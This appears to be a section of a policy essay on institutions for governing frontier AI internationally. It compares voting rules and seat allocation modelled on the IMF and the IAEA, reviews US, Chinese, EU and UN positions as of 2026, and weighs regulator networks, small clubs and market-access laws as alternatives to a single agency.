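If every state had one vote, the United States and China would together have two votes out of 193, although nearly all frontier training takes place in those two countries. Other states could easily pass decisions, but they would struggle to enforce them because neither country would be likely to remain a member.

Weighted votes give large states a reason to join. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes and can block the most important decisions alone, because they require 85%. If an AI body weighted votes by GDP, the United States would have roughly 26% and China 17%. Under a two-thirds rule, they could block a decision together but not alone. Weighting votes by computing power would leave other states with almost no influence.

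Consensus formally gives each member a veto, but Trager and colleagues observe that in practice it favours powerful states, which can better withstand the pressure on a government that holds out alone.

The IAEA's 35-member board reserves seats for states advanced in nuclear technology but gives every member one vote. The outgoing board names the ten most advanced states. If any of eight world regions has no state among the ten, the board also names the most advanced state in that region. In practice this fills 13 seats. The agency's full membership elects the other 22 states, with a quota for each region. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the advanced states are guaranteed seats but have neither a majority nor a veto.

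The board has used this freedom to act over members' objections. In 2006 it reported Iran to the Security Council by 27 votes to 3, with five abstentions. In March 2022 it adopted a resolution deploring Russia's actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites by 26 votes to 2, with Russia and China opposed. Russian troops seized Ukraine's largest nuclear power plant the next day, and Russia kept its seat on the board. A board without vetoes can reach a finding against a major power, but it depends on other states to act on that finding.

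The formula would need changes for AI. Reserving ten seats for the most advanced states would give eight of them to countries far behind the leading two. Suppose a board of 21 had two seats for the states with the most frontier training, five for other states that host large data centres or make essential equipment, and 14 for states elected by region. The elected states could pass any decision with 11 votes, even if all seven of the other members objected. The United States would probably refuse to join on those terms. If every decision also needed the consent of both leading states, they would join more readily, but each could block any decision about its own companies.

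One compromise is to use different voting rules for different decisions. The two leading states could have a veto over new standards, which bind them for years, but not over findings about whether a state had met existing ones. A state could also lose its vote on findings about its own regulator. This would prevent new standards from being imposed on the leading states without letting them excuse their own violations.

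Someone must also decide which states are the most advanced. Trager and colleagues want the seats to change hands as capabilities change, which in AI could mean a new ranking every year. A ranking by training compute would be easy to check, but it would reward a government for building larger models. If the ranking also counted skill in testing models, a state such as the United Kingdom would have a claim to a seat without racing to train larger ones.

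The table compares the options by their effect on participation and on legitimacy, meaning the willingness of states to accept decisions they dislike.

| Rule | Participation it gains | Legitimacy it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | States without developers | The leading states would see themselves as permanently outvoted |
| Votes weighted by GDP | Large economies | Poor states bear the risks with almost no votes |
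| Reserved seats without a veto | Leading states that mainly want to be present | Other states may resent seats that nobody elected |
| Reserved seats with a veto | Leading states that fear adverse findings | The body looks unable to act against its strongest members |
| Consensus | Almost everyone | Repeated deadlock makes the body look useless |

States without frontier developers may care more about access to the technology than about votes. The IAEA, to which 178 of the UN's 193 members belong, both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy. Belfield would give an international AI agency the same two tasks, including help with skills and computing infrastructure. That would attract poorer countries, but an agency that promotes a technology may be reluctant to publicise the technology's failures. Giving each task its own budget and director would reduce this conflict.

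### The United States and China

The United States rejects an international regulator. In September 2025 the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. President Trump repeated this position on 19 November 2026 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and said the United States would not allow it. He also called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management.

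China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. The Express Tribune (2025) reported his view that the body could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". But Chatham House thinks China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its models' parameters or training methods.

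After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in terminology. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while China called it the "AI Dialogue". The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

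In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would be the part of the dialogue most relevant to auditing, because two regulators can compare methods without opening a company's files.

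The main AI result Bessent reported from the Shenzhen meeting was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi also told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

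The incident channel also needs better domestic reporting before it can carry much information. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on which ones to pass on. American state laws send such reports to state offices, so the federal government might learn of an incident too late to warn China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results in September might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. The channel could still shorten delays like the one before OpenAI told Australia about its breach, if both governments use it promptly.

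### Other governments and the United Nations

The European Union supports international cooperation but has not made a world inspectorate its goal. In February 2025 it joined China, India and dozens of other governments in signing the Paris AI summit's statement, which called for more coordination in international governance. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had wanted it to launch a world AI organisation with binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. But Kerry and colleagues note that by the time the summit opened, its website read "one single governance initiative is not the answer". In Chatham House's view, the Union has since moved from safety towards competitiveness, partly because it fears an American reaction.

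Like the United States, the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. It has continued to invest in testing models. Ministers had promised a bill to regulate frontier developers, but a government update on AI in September 2026 did not list one.

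Governments without frontier developers have mostly asked for a say in AI governance and access to AI resources. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa, Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates as well as China and Russia, called for AI governance centred on the UN. According to Chatham House, many developing countries put access to computing power and data ahead of making their own rules because they depend on the United States or China for the technology. Some states support a central role for the UN while also working with the United States. India and the Emirates backed the BRICS position, and in November 2026 both also signed an American-led declaration on protecting sensitive technology.

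In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies that deal only with civilian AI. The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity and report each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

The United States resisted even this modest arrangement. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel can still help states agree about the dangers, which they must do before they can agree on a threshold. But since the United States objected to a scientific panel, it is unlikely to admit international inspectors.

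### The case against an international tier

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that institutional design cannot overcome states' lack of incentive to join. The United States can regulate its developers through its own laws, so it would gain little from a treaty and would have to open its most valuable companies to foreigners. A Chinese-led body without equal American support would also struggle, because other countries would risk losing access to American chips and models by joining. Leicht thinks successful agreements on civilian technology avoided exposing secrets relevant to security. AI inspection could reveal such secrets, so he compares it to disarmament, where treaties are rare and hard to enforce.

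Researchers have answered part of this objection with tests that disclose little about a model and with signed records from chips. Leicht accepts that verification is becoming technically possible but doubts that suspicious governments will trust it. That doubt applies less to black-box tests of models sold to the public, because rivals can already run those tests.

Agreement may also come too slowly. Leicht uses the EU's AI Act as a warning. Technical officials began it as a law about consumer products, but as AI became more prominent, heads of government took over and reopened compromises the officials had made. A world treaty would face the same problem with many governments at once, and each might discover a different reason to care about AI during the talks.

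A single international body can also give way to pressure. In 2021 the World Bank ended *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries by their business regulations, after an outside law firm found that staff had altered data under pressure from senior leaders. One set of changes improved China's position while the bank was asking its members for more capital. A body that certified national AI regulators would similarly judge the states that funded it. It could publish the evidence behind each score for outsiders to check, but secrecy around frontier AI would limit how much it could release.

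Leicht concludes that states will act together only in response to a crisis, and he recommends preparing narrow agreements for that moment. His main example is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which China, Russia and the United States all supported. But the example also supports having a standing body, because the negotiators could rely on IAEA inspectors with decades of experience. A government that signed an emergency AI agreement now would have no equivalent. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, so existing inspectors do not guarantee that an agreement lasts.

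### The case that foreigners need more protection

Without an international tier, people outside the United States and China would depend on regulators they cannot vote out, appeal to or question. Even an honest and skilled national regulator will reject some worthwhile safeguards if most of the harm they would prevent is abroad.

Trager and colleagues add that leaving regulation to each country would probably produce weak rules in some places and conflicting ones in others. A pathogen designed with a model in one country could spread from another, where the regulator had no warning. Belfield responds to two common objections to an international agency, that governments disagree about the danger and that a finished model is only software. He argues that tests of new models can settle part of the disagreement, and that training a model takes visible buildings and a great deal of electricity.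 He also notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

These arguments show that national regulation leaves a gap, but they do not give the home state a reason to accept outside control. The objections about consent are harder to answer than those about design, so it matters how much of the gap other arrangements could fill while the leading states refuse to accept a new organisation.

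### Three substitutes that need no new organisation

Regulators could work as a network, a few states could form a club, or single states could apply their own laws to foreign developers. The table sets out what each arrangement could do.

| Task | Network of regulators | Small club | National law through market access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Shared methods that bind nobody | Common rules for members | Rules for developers that want the market |
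| Granting licences | Cannot | Members can require licences and honour one another's refusals | Can license sales, but not training abroad |
| Gathering audit evidence | Joint tests on models that members can already reach | Deep audits by trusted allies | Black-box tests, and documents as a condition of sale |
| Judging the evidence | Can compare results | A joint panel, if members agree to one | Each state judges for itself |
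| Imposing penalties | Cannot | Members can restrict trade and chips | Fines and exclusion from the market |
| Responding to incidents | Quick warnings | Orders to stop runs in members' territory | Withdrawal of products at home |

Kerry and colleagues favour what they call a network of networks. Different groups can try different rules at the same time, and if one group fails or loses a member, the others continue. A single organisation would lack that variety, and a mistake in its standard would affect everyone. The international network of AI safety institutes already does some of this work by comparing tests. But a network cannot make a reluctant home state adopt a costly safeguard.

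A club could change the home state's decision if its members counted their losses together. A safeguard that costs C and prevents harm of B is worthwhile for the club once its members bear more than C/B of the harm. In the earlier example, where a safeguard costs 40 and prevents harm of 100, the members must bear more than 40%. If the home state bears 20%, partners that bear another 21% are enough, provided they offer the home state something in return, such as easier access to their markets. A club can therefore correct much of the home state's bias without including the whole world, though it would still undervalue harm to everyone outside it.

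Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, is one possible starting point. On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed its declaration on protecting technology and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The ten countries have about a quarter of the world's people and two-fifths of its economic output, so whether they would bear 40% of the harm depends on whether harm is measured by population or output. They include the main home state and some likely host states.

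The group's purpose is to secure supplies and protect secrets, and nothing obliges it to take up auditing. Its members are allies, so they could admit one another's inspectors more easily than rivals could. But the Netherlands, which makes essential chipmaking machines, and Taiwan, which makes essential chips, are not signatories. A club of American allies would also have no authority over Chinese developers, and it could harden the division between the United States and China. Trager and colleagues nevertheless think a small agreement could help bring about a larger one, because a club that works gives the states outside it a reason to negotiate.

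A state can also act alone by setting conditions for access to its market. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, summarise an expert meeting on how a British law could do this. They suggest applying the law to foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. The government would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could and keep the power to act directly in an emergency. They also hope for a "London Effect", in which companies follow British rules elsewhere too.

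The size of the market limits what such a law can require. Suppose a developer earns a profit of 500 worldwide and a safeguard would cost it 40. If 3% of its profit comes from Britain, it would lose 15 by leaving, so it would leave rather than comply. If 20% comes from the European Union, it would lose 100 by leaving, so it would comply. Britain alone could obtain only safeguards that cost less than 15. It could obtain more expensive ones by adopting the same condition as other countries on the same date.

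Some safeguards protect only the country that demands them. A developer can, for example, install a filter for British users and leave it off elsewhere. Stronger security during training or a change to the model itself protects everyone, because the company uses the same model in every market. Affected states would therefore help one another most by demanding these broader safeguards, but they are also the hardest to check from abroad. Chatham House adds that the EU's AI rules have not yet spread to other countries as its privacy rules did, partly because governments want American or Chinese investment.

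Restricting access to its market gives a country no control over a developer that has no customers there, or over one that publishes its model for anyone to copy. Caputo and colleagues suggest offering free evaluations and safety certificates to developers of these open models. Britain already has the testers to do this, and companies that want to reassure their users might accept. But a developer with something to hide would decline, and its own government would still be the only one that could order an inspection.
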